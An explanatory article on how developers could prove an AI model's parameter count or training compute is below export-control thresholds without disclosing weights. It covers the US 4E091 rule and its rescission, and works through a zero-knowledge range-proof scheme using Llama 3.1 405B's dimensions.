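# Verifying model size claims for export control without disclosing weights

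## What a size claim says and what checking it requires

Some export controls and reporting laws apply to an AI model only above a certain size. Lawmakers measure size by the number of learned values in the model or by the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Many developers of leading commercial models publish neither figure and keep the models on their own servers, so a regulator mostly has to take the developer's word for which side of a legal line a model falls on. Cryptographers, chip engineers and policy researchers have proposed ways for a developer to prove that a model's size is within a stated bound while keeping the model itself private. A size claim is the statement that the model is within that bound. The developer who makes the claim is the prover, and the regulator or auditor who checks it is the verifier.

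### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a set of instructions for combining them, called the architecture. The developer sets the parameters by training the model on text split into words and word fragments, called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Most training happens in pre-training, a long run over trillions of tokens. Post-training then uses smaller amounts of data to turn the result into a usable assistant. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

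Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the standard shortcut for estimating it. To predict one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so four more. For N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

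C ≈ 6ND.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives all three quantities: 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. The formula yields 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25. (Meta may well have used the same formula, in which case the match says little about how exact it is.)

D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a model trained on only 61 billion tokens of text, repeated 164 times, for a D of about 10 trillion. A bound on a model's parameter count does not bound its training compute, or vice versa, as two other examples in the guidelines show. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth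 as many, but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer used eleven times as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues also left out the compute used for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in its context. The ratio of that compute to the rest is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values the model carries along for each token). This is negligible for short texts and wide models, but not when developers train on very long documents. The Commission, which offers 6ND for "some dense" large models, notes in a footnote that this ratio must be small, but uses the number of parameters instead of the width. Every modern language model meets that version of the condition.

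The Commission also accepts compute counts based on hardware, which developers get by multiplying the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed, and the share of peak speed they actually reached.

### Total and active parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to process every token. Many of the largest models released since are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many parallel blocks of parameters (the experts) and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a total parameter count of 2.8 trillion and an active count of 104 billion, the number of parameters it uses on any one token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

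The result depends heavily on which parameter count goes into the formula. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active ones and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training. With the active count, 6ND comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With the total count, it comes to 3.2 × 10^26, about 33 times as much. The two results fall on opposite sides of two legal thresholds. Above 10^25 FLOP, EU law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A US export rule of January 2025 set the threshold for controlling model weights at 10^26 FLOP.

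The active count is the better input for estimating compute, since an idle expert does no arithmetic. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses it that way. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total count, which is harmless for the dense models it is meant for but would greatly overstate compute for DeepSeek's. For other designs, the guidelines let providers count the operations in each pass directly. Even with the active count, the 9.7 × 10^24 figure is only about 3 per cent below the EU line, and it covers pre-training alone, so whether this model is over the line depends on what other compute is counted.

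Lawmakers who limit parameter count have to specify whether they mean total or active parameters, since neither is the natural choice. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that a mixture-of-experts model must hold all its experts in memory even though only a few process any given token. The total count therefore tracks the memory needed to run the model, while the active count tracks the computation per token.

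They also have to decide whether to count embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers at the input, and the matching table at the output. Either choice is honest, but the totals differ. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists the largest at 376.1 billion parameters without both tables and 379.2 billion with them, an increase of less than 1%. For the smallest, including them raises the count from 0.88 to 1.08 billion, an increase of more than a fifth. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives its model 3.31 billion active parameters under a convention of the chipmaker Nvidia and 3.75 billion with the input table included.

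### Secrecy, and who gains from which error

Anyone with a copy of the weights and the architecture can run the model without paying to train it, so developers guard the weights. The architecture and training recipe are also valuable because competitors can learn from them what worked. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes companies afraid of losing the insights behind their advantage, and governments afraid that rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

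Companies seem to be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found training compute among the subjects on which companies reveal least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because the indicators and the set of companies changed between editions. Some individual companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

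Outsiders can estimate a model's size without its weights, but their estimates are not always accurate. While Kimi K3's weights were still private, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, about half the official figure. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, or one in 56, and a 56th of its 2.8 trillion parameters is exactly 50 billion. The estimate may have treated the whole model as experts and missed the parts that every token passes through. Once the weights are published, anyone can count the parameters, but they still can't determine the training compute, because the weights don't record how many tokens the model was trained on.

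A developer who wants to avoid a rule gains by stating a low figure, so the regulator needs an upper bound, a proof that the model has at most a given number of parameters or that its training took at most a given number of operations. Sometimes a developer gains by stating a high figure. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that the company advertised Kimi K3 as the first open-source model in the three-trillion class, and a company seeking that kind of publicity would like its number to be large. A high figure can also help a firm under EU law. The Commission's guidelines give a firm that modifies someone else's model a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The higher the stated figure for the original, the more training the firm can do before the duties begin,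 so the regulator would want a lower bound on the original's training compute.

Lower bounds are much easier to prove than upper bounds. A developer can show that it used at least 10^25 operations by producing records of that many, regardless of what else it ran. To prove an upper bound, it must also show that any operations missing from its records would not take the total above the bound.

### Three questions for any proof of size

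Anyone who receives such a proof has to ask:

1. Was the quantity counted by the agreed rule?
2. Is the checked model the one that the developer exports or deploys?
3. Was anything left out of the count?

The counting rule covers much more than whether to count total or active parameters. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the US rule of January 2025 defined parameters as any value learned during training. It counted later fine-tuning among the operations but not the collection and curation of data. The European Commission tells providers to include the computation used to generate any synthetic training data that isn't public, even for samples they discarded. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of reward models (auxiliary models that grade the main model's answers). The compute behind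 existing models counts if a developer merges their weights into a new model, but need not count if the developer trains the new model to imitate them (distillation).

DeepSeek, for example, trained a separate specialist model for each domain and then distilled the specialists into DeepSeek-V4. On a plain reading of the guidelines, the compute used to turn the base model into specialists does not count towards the total, but it would have counted if DeepSeek had combined the specialists by averaging their weights. The Commission also allows an error of 30 per cent of the reported estimate, so a provider could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A cryptographic proof can verify an exact count of operations, but someone still has to decide which operations to include.

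An auditor must also confirm that the model being checked is the one the developer ships. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, note that people who use a model over the internet cannot tell which version they are getting, so a seller can substitute a cheaper one. A developer avoiding a size rule would instead show the auditor a small model while shipping a large one. The two models can also differ without any deception, because developers keep training their models. A statement about training compute that was true of the weights in March may be false of the weights in June.

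Omissions are probably the hardest of the three to rule out. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, observe that compute thresholds currently rest on self-reporting, and that without an independent witness all the evidence comes from the developer, who could fabricate consistent records of computations that never took place. For an upper bound, the worry is instead that the developer left real computations out of the records. Even if every record were genuine, the total could be too low because the developer did half the training in a second data centre, or started from weights that had already been trained for months and presented them as untrained.

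### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation

A commitment is a short value that binds a developer to a set of hidden data. To make one, the developer runs the weights through a public procedure and publishes the result. According to Balan and colleagues, this is useful because the value reveals nothing about the data and the developer cannot later produce different data that matches it. An auditor who has examined the model behind a commitment can then check whether the deployed model matches the same commitment, which mostly answers the question of identity. But a developer can commit to any list of numbers, including the weights of the wrong model.

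A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A prover can always prove a true statement and has almost no chance of passing off a false one. Combined with a commitment, such a proof can show, for example, that the list behind a published value has fewer than a given number of entries, without revealing the entries. The proof guarantees only the statement being proved, so a valid proof about the wrong quantity does not help a regulator. Such proofs are also slow to produce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the fastest existing system takes 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters, and a full training run involves millions of forward and backward passes through far larger models.

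Attestation relies on hardware instead of mathematics alone. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a statement about which code and data it is running. The code runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Recent Nvidia chips offer this as "confidential computing". Harack thinks it is good enough to begin verifying commercial models, but would not count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China to break it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few firms own the chip designs, and rival states may not want their agreements to depend on any one firm's supply chain. An attestation also covers only the chip that signs it, and a developer may own other chips.

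## The US control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items. Exporters check whether their product is on it and, if so, which destinations require a licence. In January 2025, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added an entry for AI models, though most of the rule dealt with chips. Entry 4E091 defined the controlled models by size, covering the parameters of any model that took 10^26 or more operations to train. It is the only size threshold for model weights in export law so far.

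### What the entry controlled

A developer needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. For most destinations, officials would apply a presumption of denial, on the grounds that weights are easy to copy and that a terrorist group with one stolen copy could keep the model's full abilities for good. They would apply a presumption of approval for 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in those countries or in the United States could often receive weights without a licence if they met certain security conditions.

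The entry also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security thought nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. In principle, then, the bureau had to know the training compute of closed models built by companies it had no other dealings with.

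The rule controlled copies of a model's weights only if the developer had kept them private. It put no new restrictions on foreign customers using even the largest models over the internet.

The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 operations because controlling models below it would have achieved little. Copies of those models were already stored all over the world, and foreign developers had their own. The bureau expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, took a little over a third of that number of operations to train.

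### How exporters were to count

The technical notes to 4E091 derive the 6ND formula for a network with a single layer and then extend the principle to every step of pre-training and later training. Exporters were to count operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This most naturally means the operations that the model's mathematics requires, even if the chips performed a different number. Developers often save memory by having the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. A log of chip activity would include this repeated work and so overstate the legal figure, but an overestimate is safe for anyone trying to prove an upper bound.

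The notes don't mention mixtures of experts, but counting operations means using the active parameter count.

Synthetic data made training operations much harder to count. Developers often train a model partly on text generated by another model, and the new model can inherit abilities that took someone else's compute to develop. The Bureau of Industry and Security required exporters to count the operations used to generate such data if more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model. If that model's weights were also unpublished, exporters had to add all the operations used to train it.

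Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^25 operations on a new model and trains it partly on text generated by an older closed model that took 7 × 10^25. If the synthetic text accounts for 9 per cent of the new model's operations, the legal total is 4 × 10^25. At 11 per cent, the total is more than 1.1 × 10^26 and the weights need a licence, though the two versions might be almost identical.

The bureau tried to limit this problem. Different checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a generating model counted as one model. If several closed models had supplied the data, only the one with the most training compute counted, and no operation counted twice. The European Commission, by contrast, does not count the training compute of a model that the new one is trained to imitate.

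A developer who owned the older model could look up its training compute. But many developers buy synthetic text from someone else's closed model, whose training compute is secret. The technical notes don't explain what these developers should do. They could not have determined whether their own models exceeded the compute threshold, even with perfect records of their own training runs.

### Open weights and the moving threshold

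4E091 did not cover weights that the developer had published. At the time, the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for now.

People who download an open model often train it further and keep the result private. The entry did not control these derived models either, provided the additional training stayed within a limit. The introduction to the rule gives this limit as 2 × 10^25 operations, while the entry gives 2.5 × 10^25. Both allow 25 per cent of a second figure, explained below, if that is higher. The entry is the operative text, and its number also fits better because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26. Under the entry's limit, a company could take an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, add 2.4 × 10^25 of its own and export the result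 without a licence, although the total of 1.14 × 10^26 was above 10^26.

The second figure allowed the threshold to move. The Bureau of Industry and Security saw no point in controlling a closed model when a better one was free to download, because nobody would bother to steal the closed one. So the entry exempted any closed model whose training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. Officials would first measure the best open model's capability with an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, then work out how many operations a developer would need to reach that level with the most efficient published methods.

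If the figure was 3 × 10^26, closed models below it would no longer be controlled. The open model's actual training compute didn't matter, since its developer might have used compute inefficiently. Better training methods should lower the figure over time, but to give exporters certainty, the bureau allowed the threshold to rise as open models improved but not to fall.

4E091 was therefore never purely a size control. Below 10^26 operations the exporter needed only a count of operations, but above that threshold the result depended on benchmark scores and an estimate of what a hypothetical training run would cost.

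### What evidence an exporter needed

Exporters generally classify their own products, and the entry did not require a developer to file its count or let anyone check it. For the exemption tied to open models, the developer could rely on guidance from the bureau or on any technical opinions published by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also send the bureau a classification request.

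The chip controls in the same rule were stricter. An applicant for a chip licence had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract for the actual quantity, so a second company had also signed for that quantity. No comparable document exists for training compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the whole rule to produce 800 additional submissions. It estimated that a standard filing would take about half an hour and that keeping records for five years would take less than a minute, but tracing the compute used to produce a synthetic data set would take longer than either estimate.

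Cloud providers were the closest thing to an outside check. The rule added number 28 to the bureau's list of "red flags", circumstances that should make a company suspicious about a deal. It applied when a provider supplied computing power to train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer that was based, or whose parent company was based, outside the United States and the partner countries. The bureau was mainly concerned about US subsidiaries of foreign companies, which might pass the finished weights to the parent. The provider was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked aiding and abetting a violation.

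Chip buyers who used the licence exception for partner countries had a similar duty. They had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside those countries enough computing power to train a 4E091 model.

A cloud provider can support a size claim without seeing the model. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. A customer who rents 5,000 of them for 60 days can therefore perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or twice that at 8-bit precision, and both figures are well below the control threshold. But the provider's records can establish a limit only for computation in its own data centres. Red flag 28 required less than this, because it concerned where the weights were going and assumed the provider knew the model was over the threshold.

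### Non-enforcement and removal

The rule was never tested in practice. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

The announcement was a press release, which left the legal position unclear for a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then considered whether the department should have sent the announcement to Congress first. The department argued that it had only begun a process and had described how it would use its discretion in the meantime. GAO accepted half of this argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), its decision of 12 May 2026. It found that the rescission was only a plan, so there was nothing yet to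 review. But the order not to enforce was final and applied to every exporter, which made it a rule in its own right that the department had to submit to both houses of Congress before it could take effect.

GAO also noted that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until the department finished rescinding it. A developer with a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations therefore still needed a licence by law, although the agency had promised not to enforce the requirement.

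On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said it had never enforced. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public can still comment. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the bureau removed entry 4E091 but kept a few of the chip provisions. The entry was in the regulations for 22 months and left no record of how a developer would have shown its count or what officials would have accepted.

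### The new control on data centres

The November rule sets a different threshold, for computing power instead of models. US export controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. The new rule narrows that position. Oddly, the bureau's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

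Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. According to Morrison Foerster, a significant volume is more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several linked ones that share work as a single system.

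TPP, the bureau's measure of chip speed, is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals the combined TPP of roughly 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

A cluster of 12 million TPP is small by the standards of 4E091. With 16-bit arithmetic, its peak speed is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of peak speed. At that rate the run would take more than ten years, and the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about a year. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve all these times. The AI Diffusion Rule had let a company in most countries, though not in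 China, import chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, on the grounds that this was too few to matter for security. The new limit for Chinese customers is less than half of that.

The limit is on a rate, so it applies regardless of how long or why the customer uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to prevent customers from either training or running advanced models. It exempts only commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts to show users of shops and social networks. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on customers subject to the limit after receiving its chips. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one.

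A TPP total is much easier to check than a training total. The inspector needs a list of chips and a specification sheet, and the developer can keep every detail of the model secret. However, it is not clear which chips to count. TechPowerUp takes the total to cover every accelerator in the facility, while Morrison Foerster describes a limit on restricted customers' access and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves them. On the second reading, the inspector also has to know who is using which machines. In either case, the data centre must find out who ultimately owns its customers, which is probably harder than counting chips.

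### Naming a model instead of measuring it

Between the GAO decision and the November rule, the US government controlled two models by name, without using the size threshold in its regulations. A letter of 12 June 2026 required a licence for Mythos and Fable, both from Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude. Officials partly relaxed the requirement on 26 June and ended it on 30 June. 4E091 was still legally in effect at the time, as GAO had confirmed a month before the letter.

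If officials can name the models that worry them and control those, they need no rule for counting training compute, and developers have nothing to prove about size. It is then fair to ask why anyone should measure compute, particularly since it is a doubtful guide to how dangerous a model is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on parameter count, training data and training compute, and a general consensus that more compute improves performance for a fixed architecture. The last condition is a weak point, because architectures and training methods change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a quarter of the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and is a far stronger model. The bureau observed that developers of closed models used secret methods to get more capability from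 the same compute, so compute was least reliable as a measure of the models the bureau controlled. And since the threshold could not fall, every improvement in training methods would have let more capable models stay below it.

Training compute also does not indicate a model's subject matter. One danger the bureau described was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that helps people make weapons. Such a model could have been exported anywhere without a licence if its training took 10^24 operations, while a much larger model with no ability more dangerous than translation would have needed one.

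The alternative is a capability trigger, which would require a licence for any model that tests show can give real help with, for example, a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. This measures something much closer to the harm than compute does, but somebody has to run the tests, and they can do so only once the model exists. A low score is also weak evidence, because it shows only what the model did with the testers' prompts and tools, and a more skilled user may get more out of it later. A developer who wants to avoid the licence requirement also has a strong incentive not to draw out the model's full capability during testing. An upper bound on capability is a claim about everything a model could be made to do, so it is much harder to establish than an upper bound on compute, which is a definite number.

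Another advantage of compute is that people can know it in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that developers of advanced models set a compute budget before training begins. They can therefore work out months ahead whether they will need a licence, arrange security for the weights and decide where to store them. The cloud provider can do a similar calculation from the size of the order. Nobody can plan this way around a capability test, or around a letter that arrives after the model is finished.

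This reply is good, but the text of 4E091 only partly supports it. A developer knows its pre-training budget in advance, but often doesn't know how much fine-tuning will follow or whether the share of synthetic data will be 9 or 11 per cent. Above 10^26 operations, the exemption for models no better than the best open model depended on benchmarks and on what other companies released in the meantime.

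The reply also supports using a compute threshold only to choose which models officials should examine, as some reporting laws outside export control do. A threshold is a much worse way to decide which models are too dangerous to send abroad. 4E091 came close to using it that way for most destinations, because crossing the threshold led to a presumption of denial. If crossing it had led to a test instead, the objection about the harmless translator would mostly have disappeared. The small chemical model would still fall below the threshold, and for such cases the government needs a capability test or the power to name a model.

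Control by name works only for models that officials already know about. They could write to Anthropic because it is a US company with well-known products. They could not have named an unannounced model that a foreign company had trained on US-controlled chips, though 4E091 covered such a model, at least on paper, from the day it crossed the threshold. A name must also keep identifying the right weights while the developer fine-tunes, compresses and renames the model. For foreign-made weights, the 2025 rule settled this by keeping a covered model under control after any further training or compression. Control by name needs a similar rule and a way for an inspector to check which weights the name refers to.

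## Proving that a hidden model has fewer than 500 billion parameters

A model's parameter count is easier to prove than its training compute, because the count depends only on the finished model, while the compute depends on the model's whole history. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 500 billion parameters and a developer wants to show that a secret model is below it. Llama 3.1 405B can stand in for the secret model, because Meta has published its dimensions, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

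### Counting from the dimensions

Llama 3.1 405B is a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which each token passes through a stack of layers of the same shape. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Nearly all of a layer's parameters are in seven tables. Four handle attention. The query and output tables are 16,384 by 16,384, while the key and value tables are 16,384 by 1,024 because Meta used 8 "key-value heads" of 128 values each, instead of 128 heads, to save memory. The other three tables, each 16,384 by 53,248, make up the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

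| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output tables | 2 × 16,384 × 16,384 | 536,870,912 |
| Key and value tables | 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 33,554,432 |
| Feed-forward tables | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2,617,245,696 |
| Scaling values | 2 × 16,384 | 32,768 |
| One layer | sum of the above | 3,187,703,808 |
| All layers | 126 × one layer | 401,650,679,808 |
| Input and output vocabulary tables | 2 × 128,256 × 16,384 | 4,202,692,608 |
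| Final scaling values | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Whole model | all layers + vocabulary + final scaling | 405,853,388,800 |

Meta's paper rounds the vocabulary to 128,000 tokens. The exact figure, 128,256, comes from a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Using the exact figure adds 8.4 million parameters to the total. The same file shows that the input and output tables are separate, so the parameters in both count toward the total.

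For any dense model of this design, let L be the number of layers, d the width, f the feed-forward width, g the combined width of the key-value heads and V the vocabulary. The parameter count is then

N = L(2d² + 2dg + 3df + 2d) + 2Vd + d.

### Committing first and proving later

A developer who publishes those five dimensions needs no cryptography, since the regulator can calculate the parameter count by hand. A developer who wants to keep them secret can follow the pattern of ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues describe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The developer first publishes commitments to its training data and final weights, along with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. Later, an auditor can send any function F of the data and weights. The developer computes F privately and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge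 proof that it is correct. The proof also recomputes the commitment to the weights, so the developer cannot use a different model.

For a size limit, the audit function F checks whether the parameter count N is at most 500 billion and returns yes or no. The auditor learns only F's output, but F can be any function, including one that prints the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say a developer might decline such an audit.

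ZkAudit's developers tested it on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking a set of 1,020 flower photographs for resemblance to a rights holder's pictures cost $108 in computing. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) has since presented a framework for proving single replies from far larger hidden models, up to the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Proving how a model would respond to a range of inputs is harder. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) took five minutes to prove that small changes to an input would not alter a network's answer, for networks of about 2.9 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 140,000 times as large. However, counting a model's parameters does not require running it.

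ZkAudit hides the weights "but not architecture", so it is of little use when the parameter count must stay secret. Later systems mostly share this limitation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving facts about the training of language models, takes the declared architecture as a public input. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, report that many systems reveal the architecture and that hiding it usually makes proofs less efficient. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, hid the architecture "with minor overhead", but for convolutional networks, an older design used mainly for images.

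All these systems prove that a model carried out some computation, so the proof has to cover the model layer by layer. A parameter count needs only the formula above, so the five dimensions are much easier to hide. The developer publishes a commitment to the dimensions and proves that the formula, applied to the committed values, gives an N no greater than the limit B. Here B is 500 billion, or 500 billion minus one if the law requires "fewer than" 500 billion parameters.

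The developer must mix a long random number, called a salt, into the commitment. Model dimensions tend to be round numbers, so without the salt a competitor could commit to every plausible combination and see which one matched the published value. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues salt the weights for the same reason, although billions of weights are far harder to guess than five dimensions.

### Showing that B − N is not negative

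If N is at most B, then B − N is zero or more. For Llama 3.1 405B, the difference is 94,146,611,200. The developer has to show that this hidden number is not negative, but most proof systems have no negative numbers. Their arithmetic works like a clock, returning to zero when the count reaches a very large prime p. For a model with 600 billion parameters, B − N would be minus 100 billion, which the proof system would treat as p minus 100 billion, an enormous positive number.

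Cryptographers solve this with a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies in a given interval. *SoK* (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these proofs, describes a common method that uses binary digits. The developer commits to the digits of B − N, then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits, weighted by powers of two, add up to B − N. To show that a digit b is 0 or 1, the developer supplies another hidden number a and proves that a + b = 1 and ab = 0. If b is not 0, then a must be 0 by the second equation, so b must be 1 by the first.

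The number of binary digits is fixed at 39, enough for any value up to about 550 billion. For a 600-billion-parameter model, the difference B − N would need roughly as many digits as p, typically about 250, so the developer could not write it in 39. For Llama 3.1 405B, the difference would fit in 37 digits, but the developer shouldn't use the shorter length, because a verifier who saw a 37-digit proof would know that B − N was below 137.4 billion and therefore that the model had more than 362 billion parameters.

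The five dimensions also need range proofs. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could enter a huge number of layers, chosen so that the formula's result exceeds p and wraps around to a small total. Proving that each dimension is a positive whole number below about a million prevents this, because the result is then always far below p.

Range proofs are small and take little computation. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle et al., 2017), which was designed to hide the amounts in Bitcoin payments, gives proofs of 2 log₂(n) + 9 elements for an n-bit range. Rounding 39 bits up to 64 gives 21 elements, or about 670 bytes at 32 bytes each. The whole statement about N needs a handful of multiplications and fewer than 150 bits, so an ordinary computer should be able to prove it in seconds.

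### Tying the count to the weights

So far the developer has only proved something about five numbers, which could be the dimensions of a model that doesn't exist. The developer also has to commit to the actual weights and show that there are no more than N of them.

The developer can commit to the weights with a Merkle tree. It puts the weights in a list, hashes them in pairs (a hash is a short fingerprint of data), then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and continues until one value is left. That value, the Merkle root, is a commitment to the entire list. To prove something about one weight, the developer shows the path of hashes from that weight's slot to the root, and can do so inside a zero-knowledge proof to keep the weight hidden.

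The length of the list is an upper bound on the number of weights. The root is the same size for any list, so it doesn't reveal the length, but the verifier can cap the length by requiring every path to have a fixed number of steps. A tree with paths of k steps has 2^k slots. A tree of 39 steps has 550 billion slots, which is over the limit. Three trees of 38, 37 and 36 steps have 481 billion slots in total, which is enough for Llama 3.1 405B and below 500 billion. If every later proof about the model has to draw its weights from those trees, the model in those proofs cannot have more than 481 billion weights, whatever its dimensions are.

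The developer can also link the list to the dimensions directly by using a single tree of 39 steps and proving that every slot after the Nth is blank. Anyone can calculate the hash of a blank stretch of the tree in advance, so the proof needs only one hidden path of 39 steps, with the known blank hash at every branch to its right, rather than billions of checks. The developer still has to hash all 406 billion weights once to build the tree, but it does that outside the proof, where hashing takes far less computation.

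The bound fails if a slot can hold more than one parameter. A slot usually holds a number of about 250 bits, which has room for 15 parameters of 16 bits each. To check for this, the verifier can pick slots at random after the developer has published the roots and ask for a proof that each contains a number of at most 16 bits. To fit 600 billion parameters into 481 billion slots, the developer would have to pack multiple parameters into at least 8.5 billion slots, nearly 2 per cent of the total. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 slots would miss every packed slot is less than 1 in 50 million.

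### Why a lower bound is harder

A lower bound is easier to prove than an upper bound for training compute, but harder for parameter count, because a developer can pad the list of parameters. It could add 350 billion random numbers to a model of 50 billion parameters and commit to the result as a model of 400 billion. Padding can only make a model look larger, so it doesn't undermine a proof of an upper bound.

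Honest developers also add padding, because the proof system behind ZkAudit works on a table whose number of rows must be a power of two, so the last rows are often filler. A verifier could refuse to count zeros, but a developer could use random numbers as filler instead. The verifier could also demand proof that the model's computation reads every entry, but the developer could then add layers that read the filler and multiply the result by almost zero. Establishing a lower bound would require defining when a parameter makes a real difference to the model, then proving that hundreds of billions of parameters meet that definition. I know of no accepted definition.

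### What the verifier still learns

The verifier learns that N is at most B and which formula the developer used, and the formula reveals the model's general design. Sharing hardware can reveal more. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZKCache*, ran an ordinary program on the same processor as a system that was proving the output of a hidden image model. By timing how the two competed for fast memory, they recovered the exact arrangement of one model's layers in 83 per cent of trials, though not its weights. A developer can avoid this by producing its proofs on a machine that nobody else uses.

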